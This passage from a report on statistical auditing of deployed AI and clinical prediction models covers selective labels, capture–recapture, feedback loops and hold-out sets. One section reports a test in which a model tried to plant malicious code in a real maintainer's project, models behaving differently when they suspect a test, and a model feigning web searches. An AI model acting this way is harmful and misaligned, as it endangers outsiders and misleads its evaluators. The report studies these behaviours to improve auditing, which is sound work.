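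Some breaches have no chance of being reported. A user who asks for instructions for making a weapon, and gets them, will not complain. A user whose delusion the chatbot confirms may rate the reply highly. Weighting cannot correct for these missing cases, because the weight would be 1 divided by a reporting probability of zero, and there is no reported case to apply it to.

The sample is also not random when users can opt out of logging. Williams and colleagues analysed ChatGPT conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, and they say their rates best represent the remaining traffic. People who want to hide what they are doing may well prefer the kinds of chat that researchers cannot see.

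Suppose an auditor cannot check 20 per cent of conversations, and 0.40 per cent of the rest are harmful. Ignoring sampling error, the overall rate is between 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 per cent, if all the hidden conversations are harmless, and 20.32 per cent, if all are harmful. This range is too wide to use, but the auditor can work out how high the hidden rate would have to be to break a given limit. For the overall rate to exceed 0.5 per cent, the hidden rate must be above 0.9 per cent, or 2.25 times the visible rate. Debating whether a hidden rate that high is plausible is much more useful than debating whether the sample is "representative".

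### Outcomes known only for people who were approved

A lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone observes. Lakkaraju and colleagues named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Bail is a standard example, because a court can learn whether defendants would miss their trial only by releasing them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists others in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

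Selective labels affect many fairness audits. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that fairness measures that depend on the true outcome, such as the false positive rate, have no single value under selective labels unless the auditor makes further assumptions.

Suppose a vendor promises that at most 8 per cent of the applicants its model rates as low-risk would default if they got a loan. The model gives 1,000 applicants this rating. Loan officers, who also see other information, approve 800 of them, and 40 of the 800 default. This default rate of 5 per cent is below the limit, but it leaves out the 200 applicants who were refused.

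Let a be the share approved, r the default rate among them, and u the unknown rate at which the refused applicants would have defaulted. The true rate is

a × r + (1 − a) × u.

Since u must lie between 0 and 1, the true rate is at least a × r, or 4 per cent, and at most a × r + (1 − a), or 24 per cent. These are *worst-case bounds*. The gap between them equals the share of applicants refused, so collecting data on more applicants of the same kind does not narrow it.

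Assumptions do. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how many times as likely to default the refused applicants can be as approved ones with the same recorded characteristics. If all 1,000 applicants look alike on paper, the results are:

| Refused applicants' likelihood of default, compared with approved ones | True default rate |
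|---|---|
| No assumption | 4% to 24% |
| 1 to 4 times as high | 5% to 8% |
| 1 to 2 times as high | 5% to 6% |
| The same | 5% |

The vendor's promise holds unless refused applicants are more than four times as likely to default as approved applicants. Rambachan and colleagues call such a threshold a "breakdown" level.

An auditor who ignores the refused applicants is assuming the bottom row. That is reasonable only if the officers used no relevant information beyond the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives single estimates only if this condition holds and every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. Where decision-makers may have known more than the records show, it gives ranges instead.

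Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0 per cent of those loans defaulted within five months. Without assumptions about the unfunded applications, the default rate across all applications could be anywhere from 0.7 to 67 per cent. They built a credit score from the funded loans and tested it on others. Its mean squared error was 24 per cent larger for people with below-median incomes, which suggests that it is a worse guide to their risk. The disparity could disappear if unfunded applications were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded characteristics. The difference could plausibly be that large if the bank refused people for reasons missing from the data, so the finding is not secure. Other applications went unfunded because the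 applicant turned down the bank's offer, perhaps for a better one from a competitor, and these applicants may have been safer than average.

The method still needs some approved applicants of every kind. If officers always refuse people with a recent bankruptcy, there are no outcomes for that group to multiply or weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for sample selection often fail for this reason, even when the records contain everything the officers saw. They propose using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. This is sensible if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the filled-in outcomes will contain it too. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual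 Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological patients, instead uses experts' guesses about whether patients would have recovered when nobody could observe the outcome. It evaluates these cases separately from those with known outcomes, so readers can see how much the results depend on the guesses.

Ignoring the refused cases does more damage if the developer also retrains on the approved ones. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which retraining this way produces a model arbitrarily far from the right one.

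### Using reviewers with different standards

The bounds can narrow without any assumption about the refused applicants if some officers are more lenient than others and applications reach them at random. Suppose the 800 approvals came from two officers:

| | Lenient officer | Strict officer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Approved | 480 | 320 |
| Defaulted | 30 | 10 |
| Lowest possible default rate | 30/500 = 6% | 10/500 = 2% |
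| Highest possible default rate | (30 + 20)/500 = 10% | (10 + 180)/500 = 38% |

Because people were assigned to officers at random, the true default rate is the same for both groups, apart from sampling error. It must lie within both ranges, which overlap between 6 and 10 per cent. This narrows the worst-case range from 20 percentage points to 4. Sampling error widens it somewhat, since the lower bound alone has a standard error of about one point.

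The new bounds can also be used to check the earlier assumptions. If 6 to 10 per cent of the 1,000 applicants would default, that is 60 to 100 people. Only 40 of them were approved, so 20 to 60 of the 200 refused applicants would have defaulted, which is two to six times the rate among those approved. The earlier figure of 5 per cent, which looked well below the 8 per cent limit, was too low, and the limit now lies in the middle of the range. To narrow the range, the lender would have to approve a few of the refused applicants at random and accept the losses.

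This reasoning requires that the officer affect only whether an applicant gets a loan. If the strict officer also charged lower interest, the lower rate would reduce defaults regardless of whom the officer approved. Getting a single estimate instead of a range takes the stronger assumption that all the decision-makers use unrecorded information in the same way, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023).

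*Contraction*, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses differences in leniency to compare a model with human decision-makers. To compare the model with the strict officer, the auditor takes the 480 people whom the lenient officer approved and removes the 160 that the model considers riskiest, leaving 320, the number the strict officer approved. If 8 of these 320 defaulted, compared with 10 of the people the strict officer approved, the model did slightly better at the same approval rate, though chance could easily explain a difference this small. The auditor knows the outcome for everyone in the comparison, but the method cannot assess a model that approves more people than the most lenient officer does. Rambachan and colleagues point out that it also gives only one value from the range compatible with the data. In this example, other values are possible because the model might have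 approved some of the 20 people whom even the lenient officer refused.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

Serious incidents are often so rare that a random sample would contain few or none, so operators rely on reports and automated scans. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents. Estimating how many incidents nobody has noticed is one of the hardest parts of monitoring.

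Ecologists have the same problem with fish in a lake, and solve it by *capture–recapture*. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. For a chatbot, user reports can serve as the first catch and a scan of the logs as the second. Suppose users report 200 confirmed incidents in a year of a million conversations, the scan finds 150, and 60 appear in both lists. The scan found 60 of the 200 reported incidents, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the others, the total is

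200 × 150 / 60 = 500.

The two lists contain 290 different incidents out of an estimated total of about 500, so about 210 remain undiscovered. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 420 to 580 for the total. If the limit is 600 incidents, the operator seems to comply.

The estimate is valid only if the two sources are independent, meaning that a reported incident is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the scan. Blatant incidents break this assumption because both users and scans notice them more easily. Suppose there are really 800 incidents, of which 200 are blatant and 600 subtle:

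| | Blatant | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Reported by users | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Found by the scan | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Expected in both | 52.5 | 7.5 | 60 |

These totals are the same ones that gave an estimate of 500. The blatant incidents inflate the overlap, which makes the scan look more thorough than it is. As a result, an operator with 800 incidents appears to be below a limit of 600. This is called positive dependence, and it always biases the estimate downwards. If the auditor can tell blatant incidents from subtle ones, applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct numbers, 200 and 600. In practice, 7 or 8 shared incidents are too few for a precise estimate.

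Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. Suppose there are 500 incidents, but staff remove half of the 200 reported ones from the logs before the scan. The scan finds 30 per cent of the remaining 400, or 120, including 30 that had been reported. The estimate is then 200 × 120 / 30 = 800. Failing to match records of the same incident also makes the estimate too high. Missing 10 of the original 60 matches would raise it from 500 to 600.

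Positive dependence between sources is the more likely problem for AI incidents, so it is usually safer to treat the result as a rough minimum than as a best estimate. A third source, such as a log of calls to a helpline, would let the auditor estimate some of the dependence. However many sources are used, the estimate will still leave out incidents that none of them could detect.

### Tests before release as a sample of real use

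Before release there are no real conversations to sample, so developers use test cases that the tester chose, usually to be difficult. If a model misbehaves in 60 per cent of a set of test scenarios, and one real session in 100,000 resembles those scenarios, then misbehaviour in such sessions occurs in 6 of every million real sessions. The test measures only the 60 per cent, and the share of real sessions that resemble the scenarios is often unknown.

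Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of standard-test transcripts as tests, and 5.38 per cent of those from real use. Exam-style questions were among the obvious clues. When the researchers replayed real conversations instead, all three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

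Forecasts of misbehaviour rates made by replaying conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, so a forecast of 3 cases per 100,000 cannot show that a model meets a limit of 5. One forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate measured after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to technical differences between the simulation and the live product, not to changes in what users asked. They also warn that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest including more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, which is again inverse-probability weighting.

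An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how hard it can be to interpret a rate from tests. In July 2026 the institute was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In one run, the model tried to plant malicious code in the project of a real software maintainer unconnected with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, with an interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent. This rate applies only to runs with internet access on and the usual safeguards off.

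The institute published its own investigation in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of this kind and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
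| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Two kinds of awareness could distort these rates. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack more freely than in real use, which makes the rate too high. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that its tool results were fabricated. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the rate too low. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer Claude models raised it much more often and also attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether these models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

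Even without this problem, the zero for Opus 5.5 would be consistent with a fairly high rate. By the rule of three, 300 clean runs give an upper bound of 1 per cent. But these were 100 scenarios run three times each, and if all three runs of a scenario always had the same result, the bound would be 3 per cent.

An auditor can treat test awareness as a selective-labels problem, in which the unknown outcome is what the model would have done without that awareness. Suppose a model's output mentions being tested in 600 of 1,000 runs, and the model misbehaves in none of those but in 8 of the other 400. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 per cent. If, without test awareness, the model would have misbehaved as often in the 600 runs as in the other 400, the rate would be 2 per cent. With no assumption about the 600 runs, it could be anything from 0.8 to 60.8 per cent. A model may also recognise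 a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified it at least partly as a test of alignment, though the question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

A model's claim that its surroundings are simulated does not justify discarding evidence of its bad behaviour. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as simulated too, and OpenAI has reported signs of the same belief in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, which was real work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. It shows that the model can behave this way, but not how often it will do so in use.

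Questioning a model cannot replace observing what it does. The researchers replayed the incident with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When asked, Mythos 5 with all 16 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every run. An auditor who relied on its answers would have badly underestimated how often it did so.

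More realistic tests would reduce some of the distortion. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several methods, such as giving the model the same tools and instructions it has in real use, or adding a test question to the end of a real session. It also draws on a distinction between suspicion caused by an unconvincing environment and suspicion caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second will persist as long as the task looks like something only a tester would ask for.

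## When people act on the model's output and change the outcome

A hospital, unlike a lender, learns the outcome for everyone it assesses, but its staff may have changed that outcome after reading the model's prediction. For example, an alert may warn nurses that a patient is about to deteriorate, and she recovers because they treat her. The record then contains an alert with no deterioration after it, just as it would if the alert had been false.

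*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff respond to the prediction with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not drop. The model then seems to have overestimated the risk, and it appears less accurate the more effective the treatment is.

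### Two possible outcomes for each patient

Statisticians describe this problem with *potential outcomes*. Each patient has one outcome if staff treat her and another if they do not. The decision determines which one happens, and nobody sees the other. Standalone performance depends on what would have happened without the model, and the records of flagged patients often lack that information.

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 80 of these and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Staff treat all 200 flagged patients and prevent 50 of the 80 cases:

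| | If nobody acted on the alerts | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 30 |
| Flagged, stayed well | 120 | 170 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, stayed well | 780 | 780 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 40% | 15% |
| **Sensitivity** | 80% | 60% |
| **Specificity** | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| **Negative predictive value** | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, or 1 minus the false discovery rate. It falls from 40 to 15 per cent. Sensitivity also falls, even though the model missed the same 20 patients, because the 50 prevented cases no longer count as deteriorations. If the hospital requires at least 30 per cent of alerts to be correct, the model appears to fall far short of the limit when it actually meets it.

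The *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, does not change. Staff did nothing different for those 800 patients, so the auditor can use their recorded outcomes as they are.

### Putting the prevented cases back

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive formulas that recover the true values. Let E be the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model causes. Here the rate is 5 per cent instead of 10, so E is −0.05. Then

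true positive predictive value = observed value − E / share flagged = 0.15 + 0.05/0.20 = 0.40

true sensitivity = 1 − (share of all patients who were unflagged and deteriorated) / (observed rate − E) = 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.80

true specificity = (share of all patients who were unflagged and stayed well) / (1 − observed rate + E) = 0.78/0.90 = 0.867.

The arithmetic is easy once E is known, but the hospital cannot count cases that never happened. It has to calculate E from the effect of the treatment:

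E = (effect on patients treated now × share treated now) − (effect on patients treated before × share treated before).

"Before" means before the hospital installed the model. In this example, staff began giving the treatment when the alerts started, so the second term is zero. If a trial has found that the treatment lowers such patients' risk by 25 percentage points, E is −0.25 × 0.20 = −0.05. If staff had already been treating 10 per cent of patients with the same benefit, E would be −0.025.

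The corrected value can be no more precise than the estimated treatment effect. A trial with about 150 patients in each arm would measure the 25-point effect with a standard error of about 5 points. Adding the sampling error of the observed 15 per cent gives the corrected 40 per cent a standard error of 5.6 points, and a probability of about 4 per cent that the true value is below the limit of 30 per cent. With 37 patients in each arm, that probability would be 17 per cent and the verdict would be undetermined. Recording ten times as many patients on the wards would lower the probability only to 16 per cent.

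Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the relative bias was about 40 per cent for the observed sensitivity and about 65 per cent for the observed positive predictive value. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values.

They also altered the records behind a real model that predicts deterioration, to simulate staff treating more of the patients it flagged. As the simulated treatment became more frequent and effective, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who does not, and 0.5 is no better than chance. At 0.24, patients with high scores had become less likely to deteriorate than those with low scores.

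### What the correction assumes

The method needs an accurate estimate of the treatment effect, and hospitals without a trial have to get it by comparing treated with untreated patients. This fails if there is *hidden confounding*, which occurs when staff choose whom to treat for unrecorded reasons that also affect the outcome. For example, a nurse may treat the patients who look grey and confused. These patients are sicker to begin with, so the treatment will seem less effective than it is. If it seems to lower risk by 15 percentage points instead of the true 25, the corrected positive predictive value will be 30 per cent instead of 40. The simulations could not reveal this problem because the simulated clinicians did not use unrecorded information to choose whom to treat.

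If the confounding is the same before and after deployment, the error in the positive predictive value equals the error in the treatment effect times the increase in the share of patients treated, divided by the share flagged. Ansari and colleagues point out that this error is close to zero when the number of treatments cannot rise. For example, an intensive care unit that is always full treats the same number of patients after deployment, although the model changes which patients they are.

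The formulas also assume that the model affects care only through its alerts. But nurses may take the absence of an alert as reassurance and check unflagged patients less often. If 10 more unflagged patients deteriorate as a result, the observed negative predictive value falls to 96.3 per cent and also misstates the model's accuracy. In two of the four simulated scenarios, clinicians treated patients less readily when there was no alert, and the estimates still tracked the true values, so the method may tolerate some departure from this assumption.

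Finally, the formulas cover one yes-or-no prediction per patient, while many hospital models update their predictions every few minutes or at every visit. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) handles repeated predictions, but its main checks assume that its estimates of the treatment effects are correct. Checking the predictions without that assumption would have required other assumptions that the data did not support.

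### Predictions that make themselves come true

Acting on a prediction can also make a model look better than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model used to help decide who gets ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Doctors withhold it from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. Suppose 100 patients fall below that line, and 30 of them would survive with the machine but only 5 without it. Without it, 95 die, so the predictions look excellent even though they led to 25 of those deaths.

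*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. In the paper's example, a model predicts that cancer patients with fast-growing tumours will die soon, so a clinic stops giving them radiotherapy. These patients would have gained the most from it, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Without it they die sooner, which widens the gap in survival that the model predicts.

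A model is well calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates. In the simple setting the same paper studies, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it has not changed anyone's outcomes. Stable calibration is therefore the wrong requirement for a model meant to trigger treatment.

### A fairness gap that the model did not cause

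Uneven responses to alerts can look like bias in the model. Suppose that 40 per cent of alerts are truly right in each of two groups, and that treatment prevents three in four of the cases it is used on. Staff act on 80 per cent of alerts for group A and 40 per cent for group B, perhaps because B's patients are on a short-staffed ward. They prevent 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of the predicted cases in A and 30 per cent in B, so the observed positive predictive values are

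- group A: 40 × (1 − 0.60) = 16 per cent
- group B: 40 × (1 − 0.30) = 28 per cent.

An auditor who requires the lower value to be at least 0.8 times the higher one finds a ratio of 0.57 and wrongly concludes that the model serves group A badly. Group A gets the better care. Of every 100 flagged patients, staff save 24 from deteriorating in group A and 12 in group B. The disparity in care is real, but retraining the model to make group A's alerts score better would not help the patients in group B.

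The same process can hide a real fault. If alerts were truly right 40 per cent of the time for A and only 23 per cent for B, the observed values would both be about 16 per cent. Recording how often staff act on alerts in each group would reveal both errors.

### A fair model that people follow unevenly

A model that is fair on its own can still make its users' decisions less fair. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) attributes this to *selective compliance*, in which users follow some of the model's recommendations and ignore others. The paper mostly defines fairness as equal treatment of deserving people, such as loan applicants who would repay.

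Suppose a loan officer working alone approves 60 per cent of the deserving applicants in group A and 50 per cent of those in group B. One model recommends approving 70 per cent of the deserving applicants in both groups, and another recommends 55 per cent in both. Each is fair by itself, but the gap in the officer's decisions depends on which advice the officer takes:

| The officer follows the model | Gap with the 70% model | Gap with the 55% model |
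|---|---|---|
| For nobody | 10 points | 10 points |
| For group A only | 20 points | 5 points |
| For group B only | 10 points | 5 points |
| For everyone | 0 points | 0 points |

The first model doubles the gap if the officer follows it only for group A. The second cannot widen the gap, because it never treats the favoured group better, or the other group worse, than the officer already did. Ge and colleagues prove that a model is guaranteed not to widen the gap, whichever advice people follow, only if it meets that condition for every type of applicant and its own gap is no larger than the human's. The drawback is that the second model approves fewer deserving people in group A. In some settings, no model with this guarantee can also be both fair on its own and at least as accurate as the human.

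Ge and colleagues examined 22,433 sentencing decisions in Virginia, where judges began to receive a risk score for some offenders in 2002. They simulated other recommendations, assuming that each judge would accept or reject them in the same pattern as before. A conventionally fair algorithm improved fairness on average, but 14 per cent of the judges became less fair than they had been without it. Judges tended to accept lenient advice more readily for white defendants. With the protected algorithm, only 2 of 170 judges became less fair, and by a negligible amount. Assuming that judges would keep to the same pattern is a strong assumption, but research from Kentucky that Ge and colleagues cite similarly found that judges overrode a bail tool's recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

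### Alerts that staff never see

How a hospital delivers alerts can matter as much as the model that generates them. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product, scores each patient every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. The model ran without showing alerts to staff, so they could not change the outcomes by responding.

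Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once, by its highest relevant score. When they judged predictions throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Many hospitals let staff mute repeated alerts, so they also modelled an eight-hour silence after each alert. The AUC then fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppress the alerts that would have come at the right time.

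No nurse muted anything in this study, and the hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients. But a buyer who relied on the 0.86 figure would be badly misled about what staff would see with muting switched on.

### Following bad advice

People also trust models that are wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. Physicians who received advice with planted errors did significantly worse than those who received correct advice, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

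Changing how a model's advice is displayed can change the joint performance of the model and its users, even when the model stays the same. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the outputs of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

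The effect of a model's errors also depends on how experienced its users are. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. If these rates held and the share of correct suggestions fell from 90 to 70 per cent, accuracy would fall from 74 to 62 per cent for inexperienced readers and from 79 to 71 per cent for very experienced readers.

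Over-reliance can also distort the audit if the auditor treats the doctor's final diagnosis as the truth. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and doctors accept 15 of its mistakes and all 80 of its correct answers. The model then agrees with the final diagnosis in 95 cases, so its measured accuracy is 95 per cent instead of 80. The auditor needs a later test result or a diagnosis from someone who has not seen the model's answer.

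### Corrections that leave no trace

Careful users can hide a model's mistakes by correcting them before anyone counts them. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. An auditor who reads only the signed notes measures the combined performance of the software and its reviewers. A hospital that mistook the lower figure for the software's own error rate might decide that review was unnecessary.

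The remedy is to keep the model's drafts, though *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that little research had compared real drafts with the final notes. Counting the edits is not enough, because some edits do not correct errors. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 clinicians said that they corrected transcription errors and statements attributed to the wrong speaker, but also changed drafts to meet billing rules and reduce legal risk. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* measured standalone performance better by having physicians rate 356 drafts for the harm that each error could cause if nobody corrected it.

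Chat logs are harder to interpret. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) separates failures that a user reacts to, by complaining or rephrasing the request, from those that draw no reaction. But a user who copies a wrong answer into a document and fixes it there leaves the same log as one who believed it.

### Withholding the model's output at random

The most direct way to measure standalone performance is to have the model score some randomly chosen patients without showing anyone the results. Because staff cannot react to them, the outcomes in this *hold-out set* are those that would have occurred without the model.

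Choosing the untreated patients at random matters because those whom staff leave untreated usually differ from the rest. Inverse-probability weighting cannot correct for this if the hospital treats everyone above a fixed score. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows how to use data from treated patients as well when a trial assigns treatment at random. The method reweights the treated patients to resemble those who would or would not have had the outcome without treatment. In the paper's tests, this identified the better of two models more reliably than using the untreated group alone.

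Hold-out sets harm some patients if the alerts work. Suppose the example hospital withholds alerts for 1,000 of its next 10,000 patients. The model flags about 200 of them without sending an alert, which is enough to estimate the positive predictive value with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. But about 50 of the 1,000 will suffer a deterioration that an alert would have prevented.

Doctors normally justify a randomised trial by *equipoise*, which is real uncertainty about which option is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that this justification disappears once a model has proved useful. They argue that patients in the hold-out set can still have every treatment, and that without such a set the hospital may update the model on distorted data, which would make the scores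 worse for everyone. In many settings there is no viable alternative to a hold-out set, according to *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022).

These replies are persuasive when outcomes develop slowly but weak in emergencies. Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out set could be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year, because family doctors have time and other information to act on. They call a hold-out set for the Epic Sepsis Model a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent. Asking for volunteers does not solve the problem even in milder cases, because volunteers differ from other patients. Randomising whole hospitals gives all patients in a hospital the same care, but a patient's chance of getting an alert then depends on where she lives.

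The best time to randomise is when a hospital first introduces a model, since nobody yet knows whether it helps. Clinics can start using it in random order, as in a Welsh trial that Chislett and colleagues cite, so that the clinics still waiting serve as a comparison group and eventually get the model too.

### Measuring the model and its users together

If a rule protects people from bad outcomes, the auditor can compare outcomes with and without the model instead of measuring its accuracy. In the example hospital, 5 per cent of patients deteriorate with the alerts and 10 per cent without them. Random assignment is still important because a before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of seasonal illness and changes in care.

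Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that such a comparison can work even when decisions hide some of the outcomes. Suppose a court randomly gives a judge a model's advice in half of 2,000 bail hearings:

| Per 1,000 hearings | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail and reoffended | 140 | 125 |
| Required to pay bail | 300 | 330 |

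Nobody knows how many people would reoffend if released without bail, but randomisation makes that number, U, about the same in both groups. Without advice, the judge wrongly released 140 people and correctly required bail from U − 140. The other 300 − (U − 140) bail decisions were unnecessary, so the judge made 580 − U mistakes. The same calculation with advice also gives 580 − U. The court can tell, without knowing U, that the advice replaced 15 wrongful releases with 15 unnecessary demands for bail.

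Ben-Michael and colleagues ran such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly by requiring bail unnecessarily. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) similarly found that AI advice had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far.

In medicine too, a model's good performance alone is a poor guide to how well people perform with it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone.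 *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that the way the experiments were run may partly explain this result, because participants need feedback to learn when to trust the advice. If so, a measurement of joint performance from a model's first month may not hold a year later.

A joint result also applies only to one way of using the model. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes strategies by whether clinicians follow the recommendations strictly or modify them, and whether the hospital can carry out every treatment they choose. A trial in a well-staffed hospital is weak evidence about one that can treat only half of the flagged patients. Updating the model creates a similar problem. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) checks the new model's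 predictions against outcomes from the old model's trial. Where the new model is right and the old one was wrong, the method assumes that the new one would have helped more, which gives bounds on its effect.

| Method | Performance measured | Main requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold outputs at random | Standalone | Patients whose alerts stay hidden | May cause avoidable harm |
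| Correct for the treatment effect | Standalone | An accurate effect for similar patients | Hidden confounding |
| Compare outcomes with and without the model | Joint | A comparable group without the model | Cannot separate the model's faults from its users' |

A hospital can combine all three approaches. A randomised introduction measures joint performance, and silent scores for the comparison group measure standalone performance. If the hospital also records who receives treatment, the same trial can help estimate the treatment's effect, which Ansari and colleagues expect to change less often than the model's apparent accuracy. The hospital can then use their formulas once the alerts are used for every patient. Sequential methods by Jean Feng and colleagues can test for later changes in performance, but they do not estimate performance itself. If the hospital adopts a new drug or starts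 treating much sicker patients, the treatment effect estimated in the trial may no longer apply, and the hospital will need another comparison group.

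## When users and the model change each other over time

Treating a patient flagged by a model changes one patient's record. Over months, a deployed model can also change who uses it, how they behave and what data its next version learns from. The theory of these feedback loops is fairly well developed, although Rao and colleagues list them as a research gap.

### Judging a model on the population it produces

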